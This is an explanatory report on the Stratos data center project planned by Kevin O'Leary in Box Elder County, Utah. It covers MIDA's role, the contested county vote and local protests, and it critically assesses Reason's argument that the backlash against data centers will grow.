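# Kevin O'Leary's Data Center in Box Elder County, Utah, and Reason's Argument About the Data Center Backlash

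## What is the Stratos Project, and who wants to build it?

The Stratos Project is a data center and power campus planned for ranchland in Box Elder County, in northwestern Utah. On 4 May 2026, the three county commissioners voted unanimously to let it go forward after hundreds of people demonstrated outside, according to KSL's *Box Elder County commissioners OK controversial data center proposal*. Three days later, the libertarian magazine Reason ran an article by Christian Britschgi, *Expect the Data Center Backlash To Get Worse* (2026), which opened with that meeting. Britschgi argued that data centers do little harm to their neighbors and matter a great deal to the economy, but that hatred of them will keep growing.

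### Why data centers have grown, and why one might go beside a pipeline

A data center is one or more buildings full of computer servers, along with the network links, electrical gear and cooling equipment that keep them running. When someone opens a file stored online or asks a chatbot a question, servers in a data center handle the request. The industry calls the largest data centers "hyperscale," and the few companies that run vast networks of them "hyperscalers." The Salt Lake Tribune's *‘Hyperscale’ data center project in Utah* (2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft and Google as the top tier, with Meta and Apple usually ranked behind them.

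AI has made data centers larger. To train a large model, engineers split one calculation across many thousands of specialized chips. The chips constantly exchange results, so it helps to keep them close together. Running the finished model for millions of users takes additional chips. These chips draw far more power than ordinary servers, and nearly all of that power turns into heat that the site must remove.

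For this reason, developers describe a data center by its power rather than its floor space. A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion. Most modern American data centers run on a few megawatts, and some of the bigger ones on tens of megawatts, according to New Lines Magazine's *The AI Boom Sparks a Rural Rebellion in Utah*. The newest AI campuses use hundreds of megawatts, and a few use more than a gigawatt.

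A campus of that size has trouble getting electricity because a utility may need years to build the lines and power plants to serve it. A developer who generates power on the site can avoid the wait, but needs a lot of fuel, room for the plant and preferably few people nearby. Western Box Elder County has all three. The Ruby Pipeline, which carries natural gas 680 miles from Wyoming to Oregon, runs through the area, and the development agreement allows the developer to arrange a connection with Tallgrass Energy. Paul Morris, executive director of MIDA, the state body behind the project, told the commissioners that all of the power would come off the Ruby Pipeline. The Salt Lake Tribune quoted him as saying the campus would "not take one electron from the grid."

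### The land, and how much of it the project would cover

Box Elder County has just under 60,000 people, according to *Shark Tank’s Kevin O’Leary wants to build a massive $100 billion data center* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The county is rural and heavily Republican, with cattle, alfalfa and dry farming, and it borders the shrinking Great Salt Lake. Rhonda Lauritzen, whose family owns property near the site, described the county's western part to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) as the "mythical American West", with birds, clean air and open range. But the area also has some industry; the defense contractor Northrop Grumman tests rockets a few miles from the site.

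The land is poor for ranching. Tim Douglas, who farms in the next valley, told New Lines Magazine that his family runs one cow for every 20 acres, while the salty ground of the Hansel Valley supports one for every 150. Shane Holmgren, the largest private landowner selling to the project, holds 16,000 acres of the proposed site. At one cow per 150 acres, that is enough for about 107 cows, which helps explain why an owner would want to sell. The land was also unzoned, as Commissioner Lee Perry pointed out after the vote, so a data center there would not violate county zoning.

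On 24 April 2026, ten days before the county's vote, MIDA's board adopted a plan for a project area, its term for land it designates for a development. In the plan, MIDA (2026) put the private part at 40,691.72 acres, or about 64 square miles, roughly the size of Washington, D.C. According to KSL's *Utah, Box Elder County officials mull plan to spur energy production*, the private part consists of three separate tracts, with a smaller one next to Interstate 84 at Hansel Valley Road and two larger ones to the south and southwest.

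Another 1,279 acres belong to the military and the state. They include part of the Utah Test and Training Range, an Air Force range in the desert west of the lake. According to the plan's survey coordinates, these acres are more than 30 miles south of the ranchland. MIDA's development standards for Stratos do not apply to them. The data centers would go on the private land.

The project area covers 40,000 acres, and the buildings would fill only part of it. In a post that Britschgi reproduced in Reason, the progressive group More Perfect Union called the data center two and a half times the size of Manhattan, which is roughly right for the project area but overstates the size of the buildings. The Utah Governor's Office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes a campus on a "fraction" of the land, with most of the rest left open for wildlife and grazing. The nearest data center would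 be about 10 miles from the lake. Local ranchers would lease land back during and after construction.

The Governor's Office did not say what fraction of the site would be built on. It noted that the answer depends partly on the source of power, since solar panels take up much more land than gas plants. O'Leary later suggested on Fox News that he might build on only 10,000 acres. The agreement with MIDA leaves much of this undecided. Once the developer has built the first phase, it gains the exclusive right to develop power plants, data centers and advanced manufacturing across the private land, and it must submit a master development plan to MIDA for each phase. MIDA also expected the project to include housing and shops for the workforce, which would make it more like an industrial town than a single facility.

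Construction would take about ten years. The developer promised to submit a plan for the first phase and finish that phase's power plant within five years of the agreement, but kept the right to decide the timing and size of the phases. In June it cut the planned acreage by half and the planned power by 17%, according to Roth (2026), in *New 'Wonder Valley' data center diagrams reveal 17% power reduction*. By October it had limited the first phase to 1.5 GW.

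### How much electricity is 9 gigawatts?

KSL reported that the plan at the time of the vote called for 7.5 to 9 GW of generating capacity, probably from gas-fired plants. Morris told MIDA's board that the first phase would need about 3 GW and the finished campus 9 GW. By his figures, the whole state of Utah uses roughly 4 GW on average.

Gigawatts measure power at one moment. A year's energy is that power multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year, so a 9 GW plant running at full capacity all year would generate 9 × 8,760 = 78,840 gigawatt-hours, or about 79 terawatt-hours (TWh). The same calculation for Utah's 4 GW gives about 35 TWh. Utah's existing data centers, also in the table, have a combined capacity of around 0.92 GW.

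| | Power (GW) | Energy if sustained all year (TWh) | Compared with Utah's use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing Utah data centers | 0.92 | 8 | 23% |
| Stratos, first phase as approved | 3 | 26 | 75% |
| Utah, average use | 4 | 35 | 100% |
| Stratos, low estimate at full size | 7.5 | 66 | 188% |
| Stratos, high estimate at full size | 9 | 79 | 225% |

The first phase would be more than three times the size of Utah's whole data center industry, and the finished campus would be nearly ten times its size.

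Comparing these numbers directly overstates the project's power use, because the figure for Utah is an average of what people actually use, while 9 GW is the most that the Stratos plants could produce. A campus with no grid connection to fall back on needs spare generators for when others break down or need maintenance, so its builders have to install more capacity than the servers will normally use. Morris also said the developers expect to have surplus power eventually, which they could feed into the grid.

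Even after this correction, the project would still be enormous. If the campus drew 70% of its capacity on average, a figure used here only for illustration, it would use about 55 TWh a year, more than one and a half times what the state uses. Stratos would use less electricity than the rest of Utah only if its average demand fell below about 4 of the 9 GW, or 44% of capacity.

Utah officials disagreed about whether anyone would build 9 GW of gas plants. Before the commissioners voted, Morris told them that the pipeline would supply everything. A few weeks later Governor Spencer Cox, who supported the project, told reporters that 9 GW of gas power was "never going to happen," according to New Lines Magazine. Cox favors small nuclear reactors, but the plan MIDA adopted contained no commitment to them. By October the developer was saying that the project's mix of power sources would broaden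 beyond gas over time.

### O'Leary, his company and the state's partner

Kevin O'Leary is a Canadian investor whom most Americans know from the television show *Shark Tank*, where he goes by "Mr. Wonderful". He and Paul Palandjian founded the developer, O'Leary Digital, and Palandjian is its chief executive, according to KSL's *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead*. The contract with MIDA is in the name of a subsidiary, O'Leary Digital Utah Development Company, and calls the campus "Wonder Valley". The name comes from a sister project in Alberta, Canada, which the company advertises as 7.5 GW at completion.

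O'Leary is the public face of Stratos, but he seems to have joined fairly late. In April he told MIDA's board that he had heard about the project only five months before. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that West GenCo is developing the project and formed a joint venture with O'Leary Digital in February 2026. Darby (2026) wrote in *The People of Utah vs. Kevin O'Leary*, a summary of a feature by Josh Dzieza in The Verge, that O'Leary "was brought in to hype" the complex. In the development agreement, however, MIDA credits the developer with bringing it the project and signing up all the landowners. Both accounts could be true if O'Leary's partners did that work.

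O'Leary Digital did not own the site when MIDA approved the deal. The landowners had consented to the project area, but the agreement takes effect only once the company or an affiliate buys the land.

The developer's public partner is the Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA). Utah's legislature created it in 2007, two years after Hill Air Force Base, near Salt Lake City, narrowly escaped closure in a round of federal cuts. Its job is to promote development that supports the military, and inside its project areas it largely takes over land-use control from the county. Its earlier projects include an aerospace research park at Hill and a hotel at the Deer Valley ski resort, where service members get discounts. Stuart Adams, then president of the Utah Senate, chaired the board that approved Stratos.

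### The military purpose and the missing tenants

The Utah Governor's Office said that MIDA, an agency for military bases, sponsored a commercial data center because the undersecretary of the Air Force had asked it to find sites for independent energy and computing power. Morris gave the same reason after the vote, adding that the undersecretary had called it a "national security imperative". Knox and Cabrera (2026), in *5 things to know about MIDA*, traced MIDA's role to January, when the state's economic development office referred the project to it. Both accounts could be true, but they leave it unclear whether the Air Force's need or the developer's proposal came first.

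MIDA argued in its plan that secure, domestically controlled power and computing protect military operations and reduce reliance on foreign adversaries. It cited Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, as federal backing, but President Trump had revoked that order in January 2025, more than a year before MIDA's board voted. Morris relied instead on a Trump order calling for hyperscale data centers. O'Leary told the board that China was building power plants for AI while the United States had "gone to sleep".

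Stratos could help the military by raising money for it and by providing computing for defense. MIDA would spend part of the tax revenue on military sites, and Mike Moore, director of staff at Hill, said this would speed up the replacement of buildings from the Second World War. Any profitable development would bring this benefit, even if the military never used the servers. The evidence that Stratos would provide computing for defense is much weaker. MIDA wrote that the data centers would cater to hyperscale companies whose clients include the federal government and the defense industry. Morris said some of the users would directly benefit national defense, but declined to name them. Britschgi wrote in Reason that the project "will provide data services to the military," but MIDA only expected this.

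Nobody had publicly agreed to use the campus. Morris told the board in April that there are only five hyperscalers in America, so it was "pretty easy to know who they're negotiating with". O'Leary said companies were seeking to become tenants. New Lines Magazine found no confirmed clients, and by summer Stratos still had no tenant, according to The New Republic's *This Data Center Is Everything That Everyone Hates About AI* (2026).

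## How did the county commission come to approve it?

Although MIDA is a state agency, it needed the consent of the landowners and then of the county to create the Stratos project area, because the land was private. All the owners had signed by 24 April, which left the decision to Box Elder County's three elected commissioners, Republicans Tyler Vincent (the chair), Lee Perry and Boyd Bingham.

### What MIDA can do in a project area

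Utah lawmakers first intended MIDA for military land. A federal law lets bases lease unneeded land to private developers if the military gets something in return, and after the scare over Hill Air Force Base the legislature wanted an agency that could arrange such deals. Its 2007 bill gave MIDA an appointed board, let it issue bonds and exempted it from land use laws. But Utah Code's *Authority Creation and Powers* gives MIDA jurisdiction across the state, not just on bases, and lets it promote development in any project area it creates. Jerry Stevenson, a state senator on its board, told a legislative panel in 2024 that "anything that a city can do, MIDA could do," according to New Lines Magazine. Stratos would be its seventh project area.

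To set one up, the board adopts a plan that defines the boundaries and purpose. The plan takes effect once the local government consents. MIDA then does most of what a planning department would do, including writing the development standards, approving the master plan and reviewing site plans. The developer no longer has to follow county zoning or apply for county conditional use permits, as the policy group Utah Citizens' Counsel's *Power, Water, and Preemption* explains.

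MIDA also gains the power to levy its own taxes and keep much of the "tax increment," the extra property tax that new development brings in. It could have taxed energy use at Stratos at up to 6%, but its board chose 0.5%, which MIDA's Paul Morris said would keep the project competitive with other states. The proceeds would go to the county. A county that consents to a project area therefore gives up most of its control over planning and part of its tax base in exchange for whatever it can negotiate.

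### What the county could have controlled without MIDA

A county with ordinary zoning decides in advance what people may build in each area. A developer who wants to put an industrial campus on ranchland has to request either a rezoning, which the commissioners can refuse, or a permit with conditions.

Box Elder County had never zoned the Hansel Valley. Perry told the public radio station KUER that he doubted anyone at the county had thought such a project could happen there. He said in KUER's *Box Elder’s commissioners felt their hands were tied* (2026) that a developer could instead take the building plans to the county's building official, who would have 21 days to approve or reject them and could object only to something unsafe. The county could also have enforced the fire code and had some say over sewage, Perry said in KSL's *Box Elder County official faced death threats amid contentious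 data center debate*. It would have had no control over air quality or water rights, which the state regulates with or without MIDA.

So the commissioners had a narrower choice than many of the protesters assumed. They could accept MIDA's terms, hold out for better ones, or refuse. If they refused, the developer would lose MIDA's incentives but could still try to build under the county's limited rules.

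### How the plan reached the public

State officials knew about the project long before most people in the county. KUER, which checked the governor's schedule, reported that O'Leary was in talks with Utah officials, including Governor Cox, by 8 January. The state referred the project to MIDA that same month, though MIDA traces the project to the Air Force's request.

Leia Larsen, a Salt Lake Tribune reporter, recalled on On Point's *The small Utah county fighting a massive data center* that a rancher on a local water board told a meeting in February about a "guy from Shark Tank" trying to buy land. The rancher seemed very worried. He later signed a nondisclosure agreement and decided to sell his own land.

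Perry said that the commissioners had heard rumors but thought the idea impossible until a landowner called them, probably at the end of March, to say he had a deal. Carlisle (2026), in *County commissioners had two meetings about Stratos data center*, reported that a MIDA employee emailed the commissioners on 26 March and that they held two meetings about the project before the public heard of it. The final vote came more than five weeks after that email.

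The public had 17 days' notice of the proposal before the commission voted. On 17 April, Box Elder County (2026) posted the agenda for its regular meeting on 22 April. It set aside two minutes each for the agreement with MIDA and the consent to the project area, which were listed between an updated fee schedule and a road fund request. The county noted that the times were estimates. The meeting included the only formal public comment period before the vote, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Silenced voices, double standards* (2026), but many residents later said they hadn't known about the project by then. The commissioners put off the decision at that meeting.

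MIDA's board met at the state Capitol on the morning of 24 April. In about an hour, it unanimously approved five Stratos measures: the project area plan, the development standards, the contract with the developer, the energy tax and the agreement with the county. O'Leary told the board that the project was possible because Utah could move quickly, according to MIDA's draft minutes (2026). The county almost acted the same day. With a day's notice, it had called a special meeting on two items for 5 p.m., but at 4:12 p.m. it posted the same items for Monday morning, 27 April.

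More than 80 people filled the commission's chambers in Brigham City that Monday and demanded a chance to speak, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Box Elder County delays vote on hyperscale data center* (2026). The commissioners took no comments, but they shared some of the crowd's frustration because state leaders were pressing them for a quick decision. Vincent complained that "we're brought this in the last hour, and we're expected to hurry," New Lines Magazine reported. The commissioners delayed the vote by one week.

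That afternoon the county posted the agenda for 4 May, which again had no public comment period. People could instead comment through a form on the county's website. Vincent told the Deseret News that more than 2,500 people did so, 262 of whom lived in the county. He said the commissioners gave priority to those 262. Cox defended the pace on 30 April, telling a reporter that he was tired of the country "taking years to get stuff done."

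### The meeting at the fairgrounds

The county moved the 4 May meeting to the Fine Arts Building at its fairgrounds in Tremonton because it expected a much larger crowd. Protesters demonstrated outside for an hour before the 4 p.m. start, many with yellow signs reading "No Data Center". Sheriff's deputies and state troopers stood by.

KSL estimated the audience at perhaps 500 people, and KVNU, a radio station in Logan, at more than 600. Tameron Williams, who attended, told On Point that there were over 1,000 people and that he had heard the county put out 470 chairs.

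It is also unclear how many of them were local. O'Leary claimed on X that more than 90% of the protesters didn't live in Utah or Box Elder County and were "being bussed in," but he gave no evidence. KVNU did describe county residents as a minority of the audience, and Tim Douglas, the rancher from the next valley, was angry to find people from Salt Lake City shouting down his commissioners. But nothing suggests that most of the crowd came from outside Utah. Perry himself said people in the surrounding area had a right to a say on air and water.

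The crowd began shouting and booing as soon as the commissioners opened the meeting. Vincent asked for quiet and started to read a statement. The crowd grew louder when he said the commission would take no comments because it had already held a comment period. People booed the manager of a local water agency, who said nearby communities did not rely on the valley's salty well water. They also jeered at a lawyer the county had hired to explain the tax revenue. Protesters yelled "People over profits!" and "Cowards!", and one asked the commissioners how much someone was paying them.

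Bingham told the crowd, "For Hell sakes, grow up" (Moilanen, 2026, *At contentious meeting, Box Elder County OKs massive data center project*). The three commissioners walked out after about half an hour, and people chanted "Shame!"

The commissioners went to a small side room guarded by officers and reappeared on a large video screen in the main hall, where the crowd could watch but no longer interrupt them. They heard one more witness and then passed both resolutions unanimously. The chants of "Shame!" continued after the vote, and Brenna and Tameron Williams remembered people sobbing. Others had shouted for a recall, which Utah law does not provide for. Within days the commissioners had received death threats and were under police protection.

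### What the two resolutions did

The commissioners approved an interlocal agreement (a contract between public bodies) with MIDA in Resolution 26-12. It sets out what the county gets and what rules the project must follow. The commissioners also consented to including private land in the project area in Resolution 26-11. MIDA's plan needed this consent to take effect.

The county won several conditions in the agreement:

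- a 55-decibel noise limit and limits on the height of buildings
- compliance with "dark sky" rules, which restrict outdoor lighting
- a place for a local landowner on the committee that reviews the development
- leases that let ranchers and farmers go on using some of the land
- payment by the developer for building and maintaining public infrastructure

The committee gives the county real influence, but only over details. MIDA's executive director or a stand-in chairs it, and the county recommends the other members. It reviews site plans and the division of the land into lots. MIDA's board, appointed by the governor and legislative leaders, still makes the bigger decisions, including whether to approve each phase of the master plan.

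The county also negotiated over money. In an email on 20 April, its deputy attorney Anne Hansen asked for $16.2 million up front, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Box Elder County wanted data center project money up front* (2026). She expected 4,000 to 5,000 construction workers to arrive about three years before the county saw much revenue. More than $14 million was for public safety and emergency services, including eight sheriff's deputies, six emergency medical technicians and sixteen firefighters. Morris replied that this was far more than the developer had expected and suggested $5.4 million a year for three years, which Hansen called reasonable. The developer then asked to recover the money from the county's future revenue from the project, but dropped the request after further talks.

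The county got the full amount, so it had some bargaining power. But the emails also give reason to doubt how strictly MIDA will enforce the rules on the developer, as it is supposed to do, because Morris argued the developer's side against the county.

The commissioners consented only to the project area, not to construction, although Utah Public Radio's *Box Elder County approved the largest data center in the country* reported that Resolution 26-11 gave MIDA consent to start building. The developer still needed state permits for air and water quality and approval to use the water rights for a new purpose. The Utah Governor's Office said the public would be able to comment on these. "We didn't officially vote and say, 'Yes, build the data center,'" Perry told KVNU, though he admitted that this might sound like semantics.

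The 4 May vote was the last one scheduled at which local elected officials could have considered whether the Hansel Valley was a good place for a data center. State agencies would decide the remaining approvals, but each would review only a limited subject, such as emissions or water, and none would consider that broader question. The developer treated the vote as a milestone. Casey Hill, a spokesperson for O'Leary Digital, said after the meeting that the company would now spend 60 days raising capital, according to KIVI's *Utah's Box Elder County Commission votes to allow controversial data center*.

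### Why the commissioners voted yes

Vincent's main argument was that people have property rights and can do what they like with their land. He also told the crowd that the project would bring jobs, strengthen national security, and not strain the local power grid. The county's lawyer presented the expected revenue, which MIDA estimated at about $30 million a year in the first phase and $108 million a year once the campus was complete.

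Bingham and Perry relied more on the argument that voting no would achieve little. Bingham said the project could still go ahead by other means if he voted no, and that other agencies would deal with many of the concerns. Perry said his vote gave the county "a seat at the table" and perhaps a way to slow things down. He had felt physically sick for over a week while trying to decide. He also resented the state's handling of it. Counties are always told that the state is "the parent, so to speak," he said, and he wished state officials had at least involved the county early on.

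Perry also said that no county official would benefit financially. Bingham later rejected allegations that he had failed to disclose a potential conflict of interest before voting, according to KSL's *Box Elder County commissioner responds to conflict of interest allegations*.

Dan Hemmert, MIDA's executive director by October, put the responsibility back on the commissioners. They "could have voted no, and the project area would not exist," he told legislators that month, according to KSL's *Lawmakers question head of MIDA over controversial Box Elder County data center proposal*. Hemmert was talking about the project area, so this doesn't contradict Perry's claim that the data center would have gone ahead anyway, but it does point to a weakness in it. The law may have allowed O'Leary to build without MIDA, but he would have lost the tax incentives, and he had told Fox News that the site's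 special designation could speed up permitting. Whether he or his investors would have carried on without these advantages is not known.

The county could also, at least in principle, have zoned the land. The agenda for 22 April included two ordinances to zone previously unzoned land, and in June the commissioners temporarily banned new data centers, though they exempted Stratos. Zoning 40,000 acres against the owners' wishes, with a buyer already lined up, would have been much harder and might have led to a lawsuit. Perry left this option out when he described his choices.

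### The complaint about speed and secrecy

Opponents had many objections to the project itself, but the process angered even some people who knew little about data centers. Kevin Ekins, who lives about 35 miles from the site, had hoped the one-week delay meant the commissioners would slow down and listen. The day after the vote, he told The Salt Lake Tribune they had listened only to "the people that were profiting from this". Christa Dangel, who had moved to the county for its rural character, first heard of the project that Monday night, after the vote. Zjani Julander, who runs a diner in Snowville, just north of the site, said officials had not given people enough information or done enough testing to know how the project would affect the town.

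The county gave formal notice by posting its agendas online and mailing them to two local newspapers. But Brenna Williams told New Lines Magazine that she heard about the project at the grocery store, when the local paper had run only an inch-long item about the vote. When Hemmert told state legislators in October that MIDA posts its meetings on its own website and the state's notice site, Representative James Dunnigan, a Republican, replied that this was "not adequate notice to the public".

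The commissioners' best defense was that they had been rushed too. That explains why they had so little time for hearings before 27 April, but not why they held none in the following week. A hearing might not have changed any votes and could have been just as rowdy, but it would at least have given residents the chance they complained they never got, to speak after learning of the plan.

Not everyone in the county objected. Samone Swenson of Tremonton also learned of the project after the decision, but she thought the commissioners had made the best choice they could with the information they had, and she hoped the project would bring jobs. Douglas had worries about the project, but he was more afraid of what would follow if protesters stopped it. He told New Lines Magazine that if other people could dictate what happened on a neighbor's land, they could do the same on his.

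### How a county meeting became national news

On 5 May, More Perfect Union, a nonprofit that makes videos about workers and corporate power, posted a video of the meeting. Faiz Shakir, who managed Bernie Sanders's 2020 presidential campaign, founded the group in 2021.

The chant of "Shame!" made the story easy to follow without any knowledge of Utah. Moneywise's *'Shame!'*, an article on a national personal finance site, took its headline from the chant, cited a TikTok video for it and ran a still from More Perfect Union's account. Anyone who saw only the chanting would not have known that the commissioners were voting on a project area and a contract, not a building permit, that they had little power over unzoned land, or that they had negotiated conditions. Nor would they have known that the commissioners had refused to take comments, which was less favorable to them.

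The video was one of several ways the story spread. CNN also covered the meeting, and Fortune (2026) drew on CNN's report. On Point, a national public radio program, later devoted an episode to the dispute. Britschgi, writing in Reason two days after the video appeared, took the scene in Tremonton as a sign of where public opinion was heading.

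## What does Reason argue about the data center backlash?

Reason is a magazine published by the Reason Foundation, an American nonprofit, under the motto "Free Minds and Free Markets." Its writers generally hold the libertarian view that people should be free to use their money and land as they like unless they harm others, and that governments interfere far too often. Christian Britschgi, a reporter at the magazine, wrote a short article about the Tremonton meeting. He referred readers to a cover story he had written for the April 2026 issue for most of the evidence that data centers do little harm.

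### The cover story

Britschgi's main example in *The Joys of Data Centers* (2026) is Loudoun County, Virginia, which is just outside Washington and has about 200 data centers. In 2000 the county's zoning administrator decided to treat data centers like office buildings, which let companies build them "by right," without approval from elected officials. Data centers now pay for about 30% of the county's budget. They also put little strain on roads and schools, because a large one has only around 50 permanent workers.

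Britschgi took his estimates of data centers' water use from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center. In 2023 American data centers consumed 46 million gallons a day directly, mostly for cooling, and another 576 million through the power plants that supply them. He put the total at 0.2% of the 322 billion gallons the country uses each day. California's almond growers use nearly seven times as much as data centers. His percentage is somewhat too low, though the national share is still small. The 322 billion gallons match the US Geological Survey's estimate of all the water Americans withdraw, much of which flows back into rivers, while the figure for data centers counts only water that doesn't return.

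He was more guarded about electricity. Data centers use 4% of the country's power and could use 12% by 2028. He accepted that rising demand will raise prices if supply doesn't grow, but argued that data center owners often pay for new power plants and that utilities like customers with steady demand. He blamed regulation and environmental lawsuits for holding back supply.

The cover story makes two points that the later article lacks. Britschgi allowed that there might be a case for regulating some of the burdens that data centers impose on outsiders. He also thought most voters didn't much care. In a December 2025 poll by Navigator Research, 58% of respondents had heard little or nothing about new data centers. The cover story went online on 7 March, and two months later he wrote that people's hatred of data centers was growing.

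### The argument of 7 May

Britschgi didn't number his claims, but the article in Reason comes down to five premises and a prediction:

1. Data centers are about as harmless as any use of land. They cause little pollution, noise or traffic, and they use about as much water as an office building.
2. They need enormous amounts of electricity, but there is little evidence that they have raised other people's bills.
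3. The Stratos Project shows how little even a huge data center can affect its neighbors, because it would generate its own power and buy existing water rights.
4. Data centers are vital to the economy, since every digital service runs on them.
5. Opposition comes from NIMBY ("not in my backyard") sentiment and a general fear of technology, and reasonable arguments will persuade few of the people who feel either.
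6. The backlash will therefore get worse as companies build more data centers.

The claim about bills has the best sources. Britschgi cited the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service and a statistical analysis by The Economist. Both found little or no effect nationally up to 2024, though the Congressional Research Service found that data centers had helped push up prices in the mid-Atlantic states.

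Britschgi cited his own cover story for the claim that data centers are harmless. The story is opinion journalism that draws on consultants, academics and government researchers. The comparison with an office building comes from the Virginia legislature's audit commission, which found that most data centers use no more water than a large office building, "although a few require substantially more." Britschgi quoted that exception in the cover story but left it out in May, when he wrote about an exceptionally large project.

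The other premises have weaker support. His source for Stratos was an article by Shawn Regan, a think tank fellow, in City Journal, a policy magazine. He cited no source for the economic importance of data centers, or for his earlier, stronger claim in the cover story that they accounted for nearly all recent growth in American GDP. The explanation of the opponents' motives is his own.

### Property rights and externalities

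The article draws on a common libertarian view of land use, that owners may do what they like with their land and anyone who wants to stop them has to give a good reason. The main reason libertarians accept is an externality, a harm or benefit to people who are not party to a deal. When a rancher sells land to a developer, both expect to gain, but a neighbor who has to breathe the exhaust from the developer's power plant never agreed to the sale.

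Britschgi quoted the property rights argument that Commissioner Vincent made at the meeting. A general rule that owners may do what they like goes too far, since it would also allow the exhaust. Britschgi therefore also needs his claim about low impact, because neighbors who lose almost nothing have no good reason to interfere.

If the neighbors would lose a lot, the same principles work in their favor, because they have rights over their own land and health. This wouldn't automatically mean a ban, since the county could limit the pollution, or the developer could pay the neighbors or build somewhere else. But the owner's property rights would no longer settle the matter, and Britschgi would have to rely on the economic benefits. An owner who harms nobody doesn't need to prove that a project is useful. But if the project does cause harm, large benefits for the country don't compensate a family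 in nearby Snowville unless someone pays them.

Stratos is also an awkward example of property rights at work. The landowners were willing sellers, but the developer also wanted a special deal from MIDA, with tax incentives and an exemption from county land-use rules, neither of which Britschgi mentioned. In *Utah can welcome data centers*, the Pacific Legal Foundation, a property-rights law firm, defended the purchase of water rights but argued that Utah should fix obstacles to investment for everyone instead of making "one-off deals."

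### Does Stratos support the general case?

None of Stratos had been built when Britschgi wrote, so it was evidence only of its backers' plans, which were unusual in ways that matter for his argument.

Britschgi took two of Stratos's features, the on-site gas plant and the water purchases, from Regan, a senior fellow at the Manhattan Institute, the free-market think tank that publishes City Journal. He concluded from them that Stratos would not increase overall water consumption. The article he meant was almost certainly City Journal's *What the Data Center Debate Gets Wrong* (2026), published the day after the vote. It argued that the backlash had become disconnected from the policies that govern how data centers affect their surroundings.

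Regan had explained his views on water more fully in March, in Reason's *The Data Center Water Panic Has a Better Answer* (2026). He argued that how data centers get water matters more than how much they use. In the western United States, a water right is usually separate from the land, and its owner can sell it. A data center can therefore buy a farmer's right. The farmer will sell only if he values the money more than the water, so both gain, and the water goes to the use that people value most. Regan complained that these sales are too slow and expensive, partly because third parties can object to them.

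But he also admitted that most data centers instead buy their water from city utilities, which usually charge for pipes and treatment but not for scarcity. The companies then have little reason to save water, and nobody compensates existing users for the extra demand. This externality weakens the general claim that data centers are harmless. Stratos is also weak evidence about the typical data center, because its backers planned to buy water rights.

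A water sale protects the buyer and the seller, but other people may depend on the same water. In *The Great Salt Lake Is Drying Up*, Regan described how the shrinking lake exposes a bed contaminated with arsenic and heavy metals, and how the wind blows toxic dust over Salt Lake City. If a sale leaves less water for the lake, it harms the people who breathe the dust. The third-party objections that Regan wants to streamline are one of the few ways they can raise this. The Pacific Legal Foundation suggested that objectors buy or lease the water and leave it to the lake. They could, but everyone downwind would benefit whether or not they had paid, so each person has a reason to let others pay.

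The purchase was also less certain than Britschgi made it sound. Thompson (2026) reports that the nearby Bar H Ranch proposed in March to transfer rights to 1,900 acre-feet of irrigation water a year. Knox (2026) reports in *New water rights law gives less weight to pushback citing broad impact* that the project's backers withdrew their request to use the water for industry in May, after thousands of people wrote to the state.

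The gas plants are a bigger problem for the argument. Britschgi wrote that data centers cause negligible emissions, but he was describing buildings that mostly take power from the grid, where the pollution comes from power plants elsewhere. Stratos would put the plants on the site. This helps his case on electricity bills, since a campus that makes all its own power does not compete with households for it, but it undermines his case on pollution. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Utah’s Desert Could Fry If America’s Biggest Data Center Gets Built* quotes an estimate that the full 9 GW project would raise Utah's carbon emissions by 64%. On-site plants may also need water. By the cover story's figures, power plants account for more than 90% of the water that data centers consume.

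His point about small staffs also fits Stratos poorly, at least at first, because the county expected to need more police, fire and medical staff while thousands of workers built the data center.

Someone can accept nearly everything in Britschgi's cover story and still object to the Stratos campus. Ben Abbott, who runs Grow the Flow, a campaign to save the Great Salt Lake, told New Lines Magazine that he had long urged people to calm down about data centers. The 35 already in Utah use a fraction of a percent of the state's water. But he regarded Stratos as different.

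Other writers used the project to argue the opposite of Britschgi's position. In Forbes, Posner presented it as an extreme case of what communities across the country object to, and repeated a warning that it could raise local nighttime temperatures by as much as 28 degrees. The project is so unusual that it is weak evidence about ordinary data centers for either side.

### Hog farms, big box stores and pipelines

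Britschgi wrote that data centers aren't pretty, but neither are big box stores or hog farms, and those don't face a nationwide revolt. He took this as a sign that something other than ugliness is behind the opposition to data centers.

Both have met organized opposition. North Carolina's legislature stopped new hog farms in 1997 after years of complaints about smell and waste, and voters in Inglewood, California, rejected a Walmart supercenter in 2004. Some energy projects have prompted national campaigns against them. Axios' *Data center backlash echoes fossil fuel politics* (2026) compared the fights over data centers with those over fracking and the Keystone XL oil pipeline, and noted that the singer Willie Nelson had joined all three.

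Britschgi is still right that the reaction to data centers is unusually strong. Seven in ten Americans would oppose one in their area, while 53% would oppose a nuclear plant, according to Gallup figures in The Week's *Will the data center backlash halt AI’s advance?*. In *Don’t Snuff Out the AI Data-Center Boom*, Meigs quotes Robert Bryce, an analyst who has tracked opposition to wind and solar farms for years, as saying he has "never seen anything like" the backlash to data centers.

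Local harm alone seems unlikely to explain these numbers, since few people would rather live beside a hog farm than a data center. Besides irrational fear, another possible explanation is that companies are proposing data centers in many places at once, often at unprecedented sizes, and people associate them with AI.

### Are the opponents beyond persuasion?

Some evidence supports Britschgi's view that arguments don't work. *The Political Backlash to Data Centers* (Rinehart, 2026) describes a Facebook discussion of a planned data center in Springfield, Illinois. The developer, CyrusOne, had chosen closed-loop cooling, which recirculates water, and would pay for the necessary grid upgrades. Commenters still worried about water and electricity bills. Some opponents also repeat badly wrong claims. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, recalled a viral claim that a Google data center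 in Chile used more than 1,000 times as much water as a nearby town. Its author later admitted it was off by a factor of 1,000.

Neither example shows that the opponents can't be persuaded. The people in Springfield may not have trusted the company's promises. C3 News Magazine, an advocacy publication, cites polling in which large majorities became more comfortable with nearby data centers after hearing what the buildings do. That polling supports the industry's case, but respondents don't have to live with the consequences of their answers, and they don't hear counterarguments.

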